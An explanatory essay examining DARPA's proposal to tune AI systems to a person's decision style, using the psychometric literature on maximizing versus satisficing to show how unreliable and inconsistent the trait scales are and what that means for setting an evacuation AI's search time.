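# Tuning an AI to a person's decision style when the trait measures are unreliable

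## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

Some research programmes try to make an AI system decide the way a particular person would. Researchers first measure how the person tends to choose, such as whether she takes risks, or whether she searches for the best option or settles for the first one that is good enough. They then adjust the system until its decisions show the same tendency. In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced such a programme, called In the Moment, with the treatment of battlefield casualties as its test case. The method assumes that people have such tendencies, that a questionnaire or a set of test cases can measure them, and that a tendency found in one setting will also appear in another. Psychologists disagreed about how to measure some of these tendencies well before anyone proposed tuning an AI to them.

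### Decisions without a right answer

Engineers usually judge an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones. DARPA points out in *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), its call for bids for the programme, that this works only where people agree on what is correct, as they mostly do about what a photograph shows. They often disagree about triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA calls such domains "difficult", meaning that trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, time and resources are short, and values conflict.

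Research in civilian medicine shows how far experts disagree in such cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him go. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation won more than 70 percent of the panel. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.244. The researchers chose hard cases (reviewing physicians threw out 60 of 110 candidates), so this figure doesn't describe everyday medical decisions. They also put each case to twelve language models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82 percent of the cases. A hospital that relied on one such model would therefore mostly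 get the same recommendation for a given dilemma, whichever doctor was in charge.

DARPA proposes instead to tune the system to a particular person's way of making decisions. Its announcement describes a combat hospital under a senior officer, perhaps a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon, who is responsible for every medical decision made there, including those made by any autonomous system. DARPA assumes that she would let an algorithm make decisions without human approval of each one only if it decided very much as she does. The agency contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose developers set a single risk tolerance in advance for all drivers.

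Disagreement alone does not show that there is a decision style to copy. Two surgeons may disagree because one knows more, or because either of them would have answered differently on another day. The proposal depends on a third source of disagreement, a lasting way of deciding that belongs to the person. DARPA has repeatedly used maximizing and satisficing to illustrate it.

### From Simon's satisficing to a trait

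The distinction between maximizing and satisficing goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who was criticizing economic theory rather than describing differences between people. The theory at the time assumed that a chooser knows the options, can rank every outcome, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, the computations this requires when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler model in which the chooser has an aspiration level that separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. His example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. The aspiration level can change, rising when satisfactory options are easy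 to find and falling when they are hard to find.

Simon also worked out what a fully informed seller would do. Each day he should accept only an offer above what he can expect to get by waiting, assuming he also chooses well on later days. Suppose that tomorrow is the last day and its only offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. Waiting is then worth $16,000 on average, so today's acceptance price should be $16,000. If the seller wants the highest average price, when he should stop depends on the probabilities of future offers, not on his temperament. But real sellers don't know those probabilities. They start with a high acceptance price, watch what comes in and adjust. When nobody can calculate the right moment to stop, a personal style could make a difference without being a mistake. In *Satisficing*, a survey of some sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022)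 conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known and can do better when they are not.

Simon thought that everybody satisfices. In a 1956 passage quoted in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016), he wrote that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'". He allowed for a little variation, since when good options run short, one organism may lower its standard while a more persistent one widens its search. But he proposed no way to measure persistence, and he did not say that some people are more persistent than others throughout their lives.

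In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) asked whether some people are maximizers and others satisficers, and wrote a questionnaire to find out. They began with 33 statements about maximizing, tested successive versions on 1,747 people (students, health workers, passengers at a railway station and prospective jurors), and kept 13. One statement is "I never settle for second best"; others are about flicking through television channels while a programme is on, or finding it hard to shop for a friend. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). Other psychologists have since published competing questionnaires based on different ideas of what maximizing is.

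Satisficing, as Simon described it in 1955, is a procedure that a computer could be programmed to follow. By 2002, maximizing had come to mean a trait, a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees, and researchers measured it with a score that ranks respondents relative to one another.

### From a score to a setting

Suppose a combat medic fills in the thirteen-item questionnaire and answers 6 on average. Her score is 78 on a scale from 13 to 91, which is high for her unit. The unit also has an AI that arranges evacuation while the medics are busy. A casualty needs surgery, and a field hospital forty minutes away offers a place. Forty minutes is acceptable. A closer or better-equipped hospital might answer if the AI keeps asking, but every minute it spends asking delays the surgery. The AI has to decide how long to keep looking.

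A satisficer would take the first acceptable place, and a maximizer would keep asking for a while. Suppose the common default, the same for every medic, is to search for four more minutes, because that suits the average medic. The medic scores high on maximizing, at 78, so the engineers raise her AI's limit to ten minutes. The questionnaire doesn't measure minutes, so somebody has to supply the rule that converts her score into a time limit.

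DARPA calls a measured dimension of a person's decision style, such as maximizing, an attribute, and it calls the ones that matter key decision-maker attributes, or KDMAs. Its programmes usually measure attributes with probes, which are short scenarios with a forced choice, written so that the answer reveals an attribute. A probe for the medic might describe an acceptable hospital and ask whether she accepts it or waits. Her results on all the attributes make up her profile. This can be a list of single scores, but *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), written by contractors on In the Moment, records each attribute as a distribution, so the profile also shows how much her answers vary from probe to probe. The profile, or the part of it the engineers use, becomes the alignment target, which the AI's decisions are meant to match.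 An alignment score measures how closely they match it, in DARPA's sketch from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match.

Much of the evidence about traits consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. It is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Its square is the shared variance, the proportion of the spread in one set that a straight-line rule based on the other accounts for. Schwartz and colleagues gave respondents seventeen maximizing items and later cut four. Totals on the seventeen-item and thirteen-item versions correlated at 0.99, which is a shared variance of 0.98, so the two versions rank people almost identically.

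Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so an r of 0.5 means 25 percent and an r of 0.3 means only 9 percent. If questionnaire scores and actual searching both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, about 60 percent of the people in the upper half on the questionnaire will also be in the upper half on searching, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A link of that size can matter a good deal to someone studying thousands of people and still leave an engineer fairly unsure about one medic.

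### What DARPA asked for in 2025

The 2022 announcement used maximizing versus satisficing as an example of an attribute and as one axis of an illustrative diagram. In August 2025, DARPA issued a call for proposals from small businesses, its *SBIR* on "Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making". The call defines attributes as individual factors that predict how people work through a difficult decision and what they choose. Its two examples are risk-seeking versus risk-aversion and "maximizing vs satisficing".

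The (contract) winners' tasks include validating the hypothesis that people's decisions can be meaningfully linked to their attributes and that these attributes "are identifiable and measurable". Three years into the effort, DARPA was paying to find out whether the thing it wanted to align AI with could be measured. Its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) told bidders, "We need to understand what to align to," and said there was no canonical set of attributes. It defined an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decisions, such as values, how much information the expert needs before deciding, or how she handles uncertainty. The medic's readiness to keep searching would fit that description well. CoVar (2026), a machine learning company, announced in April of that year that it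 had won a contract under the call.

Contractors on the older programme have written more confidently. Cohn and colleagues describe attributes as "stable, psychologically grounded traits" and as "domain-agnostic", meaning not specific to one field of work. Maximizing played a small part in their research, as one of three attributes in an early internal test. The later triage trials used other attributes, such as how strongly a medic prioritizes saving the most people. The closest to maximizing in those trials is perhaps "Search or Stay", the priority a medic gives to looking for more casualties over treating the ones she has, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The evidence on maximizing itself therefore has to come mainly from psychology.

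### The argument in seven premises

DARPA has not published a formal argument for personal settings, but the pieces above together form one. The medic's ten minutes are justified only if roughly the following is true.

1. The attribute is one thing. Never settling for second best, flicking through channels and struggling to buy a present must all be signs of a single quality, and it must be the quality at work when someone holds out for a better hospital. Psychologists call the quality that a scale is supposed to measure a construct.

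2. A person's score is repeatable. Had the medic filled in the questionnaire a day later, she would have scored close to 78 again. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error.

3. The disposition lasts. The army measures her in training and uses the result on deployment, perhaps a year or more afterwards. Stability is how far people keep their rank on a trait over such periods, once one has allowed for error in the scores.

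4. It carries across situations. The questionnaire covers shopping, television and jobs, and the AI arranges evacuations. The more a person's behaviour depends on the kind of situation (its situational specificity), the less the one can reveal about the other. Cohn and colleagues assume that an attribute stays the same underneath even when a medic's visible choices shift with circumstances.

5. It predicts choices. Medics with high scores must in fact search longer than medics with low ones, and by enough to matter. This is predictive validity. A trait could be real and lasting and still have little to do with what people choose.

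6. Engineers can set an AI to it and check the match. They need a rule that turns the score into behaviour, and an alignment score that rises when the AI decides more like the medic and not for some other reason. They also need to know how high that score could go, since the medic would not repeat all her own answers if she faced the same probes twice. The best match that any model can reach under that limit is the noise ceiling.

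7. Using it beats a common default. Ten minutes must come closer than four to what the medic would have done herself. DARPA's own yardstick is a different one, whether people become more willing to hand decisions over, and the two could come apart if medics trusted an AI for reasons that had little to do with how well it matched them.

A failure at one of these steps does not always defeat the proposal. If the medic's disposition faded within a year, the army could measure her again. If shopping habits did not predict evacuation decisions, researchers could write probes about evacuation, roughly as the triage teams did. A failure of the seventh premise can't be fixed this way. A profile that is noisy, dated and partly irrelevant can still be useful if it moves the AI closer to the medic than four minutes would. If it doesn't, the army did not need the questionnaire to match her decisions.

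## What maximizing means, and whether it is one trait

The case for personal settings assumes that maximizing is a single construct. Psychologists can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from evidence such as questionnaire answers, and they may be wrong. The statements about second best and television channels may have nothing in common except that they appear on the same questionnaire.

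Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, use two old terms for mistakes that names make hard to notice. The jingle fallacy is treating different things as one because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two names. Both matter when tuning an AI to a person. If psychologists use "maximizing" for several qualities, two teams of engineers could each set an AI to the same medic's maximizing score and end up with systems that behave differently. And if part of what psychologists call maximizing is another trait, the AI will copy that trait too, even if no one decided it should.

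### Thirteen statements and one total

Psychologists usually use factor analysis to check whether a scale measures a single trait. They compute the correlation between the answers to every pair of statements, then look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the pattern of correlations. Each statement gets a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely answers to that statement follow the factor. If the scale measures one trait, one factor should account for most of the pattern.

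Schwartz and colleagues ran a closely related analysis on their thirteen statements and found three clusters, which were about having high standards, looking through the options, and finding decisions hard. As Cheek and Schwartz point out, the team still added all the answers into a single total and used only that total in its four studies.

The usual figure in support of a total is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the statements hang together. For statements with the same spread, it depends on their number, k, and on the average correlation between them, r̄:

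α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alpha for the 2002 scale was 0.71, just above the 0.70 that many psychologists accept for research. But with thirteen statements, an average correlation between them of about 0.16 is enough to reach 0.71. An alpha of this size also doesn't show that the scale has only one dimension, since three separate clusters of statements can produce it.

In *A short form of the Maximization Scale*, Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues (2008), including Schwartz and another of the scale's original authors, reanalyzed the scale using ten existing samples totaling about 5,200 people. They named the clusters high standards (three statements), alternative search (six) and decision difficulty (four). Alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across the samples, and six of the thirteen statements had average loadings below 0.50 on their own factor. The search factor depended mostly on two statements,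 about changing television channels and trying other stations on the car radio, so it largely measures a habit with broadcast media. The statements about looking out for a better job and treating relationships like clothes to try on had loadings below 0.40.

The clusters are also only weakly correlated. Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing tendency*, scored them separately for 539 students. Search and difficulty correlated at 0.32, search and standards at 0.17, and difficulty and standards at 0.06, so the pairs shared about 10 percent, 3 percent and less than 1 percent of their variance.

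The medic's total of 78 can therefore mean several things. The search statements can contribute up to 42 points, the difficulty statements up to 28 and the standards statements up to 21. She might have full marks for search and standards and only moderate difficulty deciding (42, 15 and 21). A colleague with full marks for search and difficulty but low standards would also score 78 (42, 28 and 8). A third person could reach the same total with full marks for difficulty and standards and a search score just above the middle of the scale (29, 28 and 21), and the engineers would give all three people ten minutes.

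### What the rival scales count

Other psychologists saw the same problem and wrote new scales, but they disagreed about which part to keep. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, objected that daydreaming about a different life, struggling to write a letter and liking ranked lists of films were not clearly connected to choosing the best. They defined maximizing as a general tendency to try to identify the best alternative, and they kept the three standards statements and added six, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes".

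Diab and her co-authors wanted a scale with one dimension, but may not have got one. Rim and colleagues could not fit a single factor to responses from more than 1,500 students. *An item response theory and factor analytic examination of two prominent maximizing tendency scales* (Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues, 2012) reports that a single factor did fit, "with some reservation", in a sample of 948. Removing three statements, including "I am uncomfortable making decisions before I know all of my options", improved the fit and left a scale almost entirely about standards.

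Nenkov's team kept all three clusters and cut the scale to six statements, two for each. Turner, Rim and colleagues did nearly the reverse of Diab's team in *The Maximization Inventory* (2012). They gave 104 new statements to 828 students, dropped high standards, and kept twelve statements on search, twelve on difficulty and ten on satisficing. In 2015 Dalal and colleagues, whose work Cheek and Schwartz review, removed two search statements from the Diab scale and defined maximizers as people who will not lower their standards.

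| Scale | Statements on maximizing | High standards | Search | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale (2002) | 13 | yes | yes | yes |
| Short form (2008) | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Diab scale (2008) | 9 | yes | a little | no |
| Maximization Inventory (2012) | 24 | no | yes | yes |
| Dalal scale (2015) | 7 | yes | no | no |

The last two scales in the table have no component in common, yet a psychologist using either one would report having measured maximizing.

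Turner's team also tested the assumption in DARPA's phrase "maximizing vs satisficing" that the two are opposite ends of one line. If they were, people with high satisficing scores should have low search scores, but a sample of 370 students showed a positive correlation of 0.28. The team concluded that satisficing is a separate quality. The satisficing scale's statements make this conclusion less convincing. They include "All decisions have pros and cons" and "I accept that life often has uncertainty", which a determined maximizer could agree with. Almost none of them describes taking the first acceptable option, which is what Simon meant by satisficing. Nenkov and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that a diner may simply order what she had last time or what her companion recommends. It's hard to say where on the line she belongs, because she is neither looking for the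 best dish nor going through the menu until something is good enough.

### How many people change label

The disagreement between scales matters more because they don't consistently pick out the same people. Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance*, gave the 2002 scale and the Diab scale to the same 237 full-time workers in the United States. The scores correlated at 0.40, even though the scales share three statements.

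Suppose a researcher calls everyone above the median a maximizer and everyone below it a satisficer, once with each scale. If the two sets of scores together follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of people who get different labels is

arccos(r) / π

where arccos(r) is the angle whose cosine is r. The reason is geometrical. Draw each scale as an arrow from the same point, with that angle between them, and scatter people around the point evenly in every direction. Each scale then splits the crowd along a line at right angles to its arrow. A person gets different labels only if she stands between the two lines, in one of two opposite wedges. Each wedge is as wide as the angle between the arrows, so together they take up arccos(r)/π of the circle.

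For a correlation of 0.40, the angle is about 66 degrees out of 180, so the two scales would classify about 37 percent of people differently. Among Giacopelli's workers, roughly 87 people would be maximizers on one scale and satisficers on the other. Two unrelated scales would classify about half of the workers differently. The correlation was 0.48 in Diab's sample and about 0.5 in Rim's, which gives 33 or 34 percent. In Weinhardt's sample, the largest with a reported correlation, it was only 0.31, which gives 40 percent.

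Some of this comes from error in the scores. To estimate the correlation without error, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the workers' alphas of 0.67 and 0.84 as the reliabilities, the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the share with different labels would still be 32 percent.

People close to the median change label most easily, and the medic is not close to it. Her average answer of 6 is about two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean of Weinhardt's students. But the correlation between the two scales is 0.31, so the best guess for her score on the Diab scale is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The army would probably have rated her moderately above average if it had bought that questionnaire instead.

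These scales also measure high scorers least precisely. Rim's team used item response theory, which estimates how well each statement separates people at each level of a trait. The search and standards statements, and the Diab scale as a whole, gave much less information about people more than one standard deviation above the mean (the top 16 percent). Only the difficulty statements did not have this problem.

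### The unhappy maximizer

The best-known claim about maximizers is that they are less happy than other people. Schwartz and colleagues found that people who scored high on maximizing reported less happiness, less satisfaction with life and more depression. The claim reached newspapers and a best-selling book. It is also useful for testing whether two scales measure the same trait, since scales that do should have similar relations with happiness.

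Whether maximizers appear unhappy depends on which scale is used. Diab and colleagues gave both scales to 191 students and found that life satisfaction correlated at −0.24 with the 2002 scale and at 0.04 with their own. Among Weinhardt's 948 students, happiness correlated at −0.08 with the 2002 scale and at 0.23 with the Diab scale. Giacopelli and colleagues found the same reversal for job satisfaction among 237 workers, with correlations of −0.16 for the 2002 scale and 0.20 for the Diab scale.

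The reversal arises because the scales combine parts that correlate differently with happiness. On Weinhardt's six-statement form, happiness correlated at −0.20 with difficulty making decisions, 0.14 with high standards and 0.04 with search. In a total score, the first two partly cancel out, so the result depends on how many statements of each kind the scale contains. All these correlations are small, and none of them shows what causes what. Regret is a partial exception to the reversal, because in Diab's study people with high scores on either scale reported more of it. Weinhardt and colleagues concluded that the two scales measure distinct constructs, so treating them as the same because they share a name would be the jingle fallacy.

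### Who draws more cards

Questionnaires can only show which statements go together. To find out which statements go with maximizing behaviour, Rim's team brought 140 students into a laboratory. Each student saw two unlabelled decks of cards on a screen, drew from them as often as they liked to learn what the cards were worth, and then chose one deck to play for points. They did this with five pairs of decks and then filled in the questionnaires. A maximizer ought to draw more cards before choosing.

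The researchers excluded sixteen students who had barely sampled the decks. Among the rest, the number of draws correlated at 0.32 with search and 0.28 with difficulty, but only 0.09 with high standards and 0.05 with the Diab scale. The researchers concluded that search and difficulty belong to maximizing and that high standards do not.

The experiment supports the search statements. Answers to questions about radio stations were related to how people drew cards, even though the two are so different. The case against high standards is weaker. With 124 people, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.09 to 0.26. The researchers had also told every student that the goal was to get as many points as possible, and offered $50 to the top scorers. If high standards make people want the best result, the instructions may have made everyone want it during the game.

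The result for difficulty is ambiguous in another way. We can't tell from the number of draws whether a student who draws a twentieth card is looking for the better deck or putting off the choice.

Diab's team had earlier found nearly the opposite pattern with hypothetical dilemmas. In one, a buyer finds the right car at the right price but in the wrong colour, and can buy it, wait for the colour or go to other dealers. The Diab scale did better than the 2002 scale on all five dilemmas, and on a set of questions about past searches for things like cars and flats (0.21 against 0.08). But all of these answers were students' self-reports, and a person who likes to think she never settles may say so in both the questionnaire and the dilemmas. The card draws, despite their flaws, are more relevant evidence for an AI that has to act on someone's behalf.

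### Would a narrower definition repair it?

Cheek and Schwartz reply that the trouble comes from loose definitions. In their two-component model, a maximizer must both have the goal of choosing the best option and pursue it by searching for alternatives and comparing them. Someone who wants the best washing machine but buys whichever one a consumer magazine ranks first is not a maximizer, because they have the goal but skip the search.

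They also separate wanting the best from having high standards, which several of the scales conflate. A satisficer can have very high standards, and differs from a maximizer only in stopping once something meets them. They leave difficulty in choosing out of the definition. If one of three options is better in every respect, a maximizer has an easy choice, so difficulty can be at most a cause or a result of maximizing. This was a considerable concession from Schwartz, whose own scale had four statements about difficulty.

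Rim's team had wanted to keep difficulty and drop the goal of getting the best. Cheek and Schwartz object that it is unclear what maximizing could be without wanting the best, and that researchers had based the word's meaning on their statistical results. They seem right about the word's meaning, but whether the goal and the search form one trait in people is a separate question that data can help answer.

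Cheek and Goebel suspected that "decision difficulty" was a new name for indecisiveness, which psychologists had studied for decades without mentioning maximizing. Earlier researchers had found correlations between the two of only 0.40 to 0.63, but most had used the difficulty statements from the 2002 scale, which refer to renting videos. Cheek and Goebel used Turner's twelve statements instead. In two online studies with 615 people in the analyses (the abstract's total of 639 includes 24 they excluded), difficulty and indecisiveness correlated at 0.85 and 0.89, or 0.93 and 0.95 after correction for measurement error. When they analysed the statements from both scales together, the only split was between ordinary and reversed wording, such as "I do not agonize over decisions". These results are strong evidence of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating one trait as two because it has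 two names.

So the narrower definition removes something that did not belong. The analysis also sorted the goal statements and the search statements into two distinct groups. Dalal's goal scale and Turner's search scale correlated at only 0.44 and 0.45. By the same formula as before, about 35 percent of people would be in the upper half on one scale and the lower half on the other. Roughly half of those want the best more than most people do but search less, and the rest search a good deal without particularly wanting the best.

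The two scales that Cheek and Schwartz recommended also have problems. Cheek and Goebel expected the goal scale to correlate mainly with perfectionism, the striving for a flawless result. Instead, it correlated slightly more with "excellentism", the striving for a very good result that need not be perfect (0.59, compared with 0.50 for perfectionism). They accept that the scale may partly measure high standards, which Cheek and Schwartz had said do not distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer.

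The second study measured search with both Turner's scale and the two search statements from Nenkov's short form, and the two measures correlated at 0.22. The pair of statements is very unreliable (its alpha was 0.34), but correcting for error raises the correlation to only about 0.39. Cheek and Goebel don't discuss this result. It means "alternative search" can itself be a jingle, one name for both a habit of checking other radio stations and a willingness to spend hours in shops. Rim's card experiment used the statements from the 2002 scale, so it doesn't automatically support Turner's.

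A score may not mean the same thing for different groups of people. A scale has measurement invariance if people with equal amounts of a trait tend to give equal answers whatever their language or culture. One requirement is metric invariance, which means that the statements have the same loadings in each group, so a given increase in the trait moves the answers by the same amount. *Measurement invariance of maximizing tendency scales* (Foss, 2019), a master's thesis, pooled 13 studies with 6,013 people and compared groups that differed in culture or language. Neither the 2002 scale nor the Diab scale showed metric invariance. Six of the nine Diab statements worked differently from group to group, though the differences had little effect on the total score. Foss suggests that researchers may be able to use the Diab total safely but should be careful about comparing countries. An army with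 recruits from several language communities would have the same reason to be careful with the 2002 scale.

Cheek and Schwartz never claimed that everyone who wants the best also searches, and most of this does not count against their model. But wanting the best and searching are then two attributes, which an engineer would have to measure and set separately.

### Which setting would the engineers change?

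In the evacuation example, the engineers used a score of 78 to lengthen the search. They could equally have used it to change the standard or the amount of hesitation, and the choice would make a noticeable difference to the casualty.

Suppose they raise the standard, so that the AI accepts only hospitals within thirty minutes instead of forty. It refuses the place forty minutes away, but if the next hospital it contacts is twenty-five minutes away, it accepts at once and stops. This is Simon's satisficing with a higher aspiration level, and the search can end within seconds.

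If they lengthen the search instead, the AI asks the hospital forty minutes away to hold the place and keeps contacting others for ten minutes. It continues even after the hospital twenty-five minutes away offers a place, because a closer one might still answer. When the ten minutes are up, it takes the best offer it has. If no closer hospital has offered a place, it takes the original one, ten minutes later than it could have.

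An AI that copied her hesitation would instead have its answer and not act on it, or accept a place, cancel it and accept it again. It is hard to imagine the medic asking for this, even if she does decide this way. Yet up to 28 of her 78 points come from statements about finding decisions hard, and a rule that converts the total into minutes would make the AI take longer because of those points.

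The questionnaire's search statements come closest to the setting that the engineers chose, and they are at least modestly linked to behaviour in Rim's card game. An engineer who had to use the 2002 scale would do better to use the answers to those six statements than the total score. She might do better still to ask the medic how many minutes she would keep a casualty waiting for a closer hospital, because she can ask that without first deciding what maximizing is.

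## Reliability: how much of one person's score is error

Even a questionnaire that measured only searching would have some error. The medic scored 78, but she might have scored 74 after a bad night, or 81 if she had read one statement differently. Before engineers turn her score into minutes, they need to know how far it may be from her usual score.

### True score and error

Psychologists mostly handle this problem with classical test theory, which splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

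X = T + E

The true score is the average the medic would get if she could answer the questionnaire a great many times with no memory of her earlier attempts. The error is whatever separates one day's score from that average. The theory treats errors as random, so they average zero and have no relation to true scores. The variances (squared standard deviations) then simply add up, and reliability is the true part as a share of the whole:

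reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

A "true" score can still be wrong about the medic. If she exaggerates how choosy she is every time she is measured, the exaggeration counts as part of T. The engineers can use reliability only to judge whether she would get a similar score again.

Reliability also depends on who answers. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that reliability falls when people in a group become more alike, even if the error stays the same. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.78 among adults, and the army selects medics whose true scores have only half as much variance. The error variance stays at 0.22, so the reliability among medics is 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.22), or 0.64.

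Published reliability figures for the 2002 scale vary considerably. *The Positive Side of Maximization* reports a Cronbach's alpha between 0.80 and 0.82 for the scale's three clusters in a survey across 31 Chinese provinces, while *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19* reports values between 0.57 and 0.59. Translation and answering habits may explain some of the gap. An army can't rely on a published figure and would have to estimate reliability among its own medics.

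### Three ways to estimate it

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring people more than once and checking how well the results agree. Each of the three common methods leaves out some kinds of error.

Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting, because it treats the statements as repeated measurements of the same thing. It therefore can't detect anything that pushes all of a person's answers the same way that day. If the medic feels unusually choosy because she has just bought a car she regrets, her answers will agree closely with each other, and alpha will count her mood as part of her true score.

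The test-retest correlation compares two sittings, so it picks up errors that come and go between days. But people may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If the researchers wait too long, people may really have changed, and the change will count as error. Researchers usually wait two to four weeks. *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Hypoglycemia Problem-Solving Scale (HPSS)* explains that this is long enough for people to forget their answers but too short for their opinions to change.

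A correlation also ignores any shift that affects everybody equally. If every medic scored five points lower the second time, the correlation would still be 1. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take such shifts into account. In the version that Hedge and his co-authors use, it is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

In *The Psychometric Properties of a Short UPPS-P Impulsive Behavior Scale*, 148 psychiatric patients answered an impulsivity questionnaire again just before leaving hospital, within 30 days of their first assessment. Their average for negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset, had dropped from 10.3 to 9.1. The retest correlation was 0.61 and the ICC was 0.56. The gap between the two coefficients is small here, but it matters for an AI whose settings depend on a person's score rather than their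 rank. Memory of earlier answers can distort the ICC as well as the correlation, and some versions of the ICC ignore the shift between sessions.

### Thirty-four nurses

Tejeiro, Paramio and colleagues (2025) list thirteen scales related to maximizing in *Validation of the Maximizing Tendency Scale in a Spanish Nursing Population*, but very few published retests seem to exist for any of them. Their own retest used the seven-statement Dalal scale, which they translated and gave to 213 nurses in the province of Cádiz. Alpha was 0.78. Two weeks later they invited the nurses to answer again, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89.

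Only 16 percent of the nurses, about 34 people, took part in the retest. With so few, a correlation of 0.89 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.94. Tejeiro and colleagues add that nurses who answer a second time may be more conscientious, and so more consistent.

The article also gives an intraclass correlation of 0.78 as evidence of stability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.83, but this figure is probably alpha. The researchers used the "average measures" version that leaves out the variance between measures, which is identical to alpha when applied to the statements in a single sitting. The interval is also about as wide as one would expect from 213 people, whereas 34 people tested twice would give an interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.89. If two sittings correlate at 0.89 and have a similar spread, their average-measures figure should be about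 0.94 rather than 0.78.

That leaves an alpha of 0.78 and a retest correlation of 0.89. Chance, self-selection or memory could explain why the nurses' answers were more consistent over time than across statements, since seven answers are not hard to remember for two weeks. Each statement may also measure something of its own besides maximizing. For example, a nurse who dislikes the word "best" may give a lower rating to a statement that contains it. She will do so both times, so the retest correlation counts her dislike as true score, whereas alpha counts anything specific to a single statement as error.

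The lower figure is safer for the engineers, because a medic's quirky reaction to the wording of a statement will recur at every sitting but has nothing to do with how long the medic would search for a hospital. The Dalal scale also has no statements about search, so neither figure applies directly to the attribute the engineers want.

Questionnaires on decision styles in general have had a few more retests. The best known is the General Decision Making Style questionnaire, which scores people on five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. Spicer and Sadler-Smith (2005), in *An examination of the general decision making style questionnaire*, gave it to business students in Britain, 82 of whom answered again after four weeks. They judged its consistency over time "generally sound". When 137 Spanish students answered a translated version twice, two months apart, the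 intraclass correlations for the five styles ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. So 0.78 is an ordinary result for this kind of questionnaire, and the nurses' 0.89 is slightly better than expected.

### What 0.78 means for one medic

Reliability describes a group. To get from there to one person's score, psychologists use the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in the units of the scale:

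standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The nurses' scores had a standard deviation of 4.2 points on a scale from 7 to 35. With a reliability of 0.78, the standard error is 4.2 × √0.22, or about 2 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or about 3.9 points (0.92 standard deviations). A nurse who scored 30 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 26 to 34. The nurses' average score was 26.1, near the bottom of that range.

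Suppose the medic's questionnaire also has a reliability of 0.78. Her score is about two standard deviations above average, and the engineers gave her ten minutes where the average medic gets four. If their rule is linear, each standard deviation is worth three minutes, and the band around her ten minutes runs from a little over seven to a little under thirteen. That is a wide range for a casualty who needs surgery, but all of it is above the default. The true band is probably wider, because most of these statements measure high scorers least precisely. A score as high as hers is also more likely to be too high than too low.

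Most medics are not as far from the average as she is. A medic half a standard deviation above it would get five and a half minutes, with a band from under three to over eight. At a reliability of 0.78, about 64 percent of medics have scores whose band includes the average, so the questionnaire can't show with any confidence that they differ from the average medic at all. (It may still be worth using their scores as a best guess.)

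| Reliability | 95% band, in standard deviations | Band in the AI's search time | Medics whose band includes the average | Medics who change sides of the median on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | ±1.24 | ±3.7 minutes | 78% | 30% |
| 0.71 | ±1.06 | ±3.2 minutes | 71% | 25% |
| 0.78 | ±0.92 | ±2.8 minutes | 64% | 21–22% |
| 0.90 | ±0.62 | ±1.9 minutes | 46% | 14% |
| 0.95 | ±0.44 | ±1.3 minutes | 34% | 10% |

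The last column uses the same formula as the comparison of rival scales, with the reliability as the correlation between two sittings. If the engineers take the labels literally and build one setting for maximizers and another for satisficers, roughly one medic in five would get the other setting if she answered the questionnaire again. The medic with 78 points has less than a 1 percent chance of falling below the median, but for someone half a standard deviation above it the chance is about 27 percent. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, ask researchers to avoid splitting continuous scores into two groups where possible, because the split discards information and measurement error puts some people in the wrong group. Engineers have the same reason to use a sliding scale of minutes instead of two settings.

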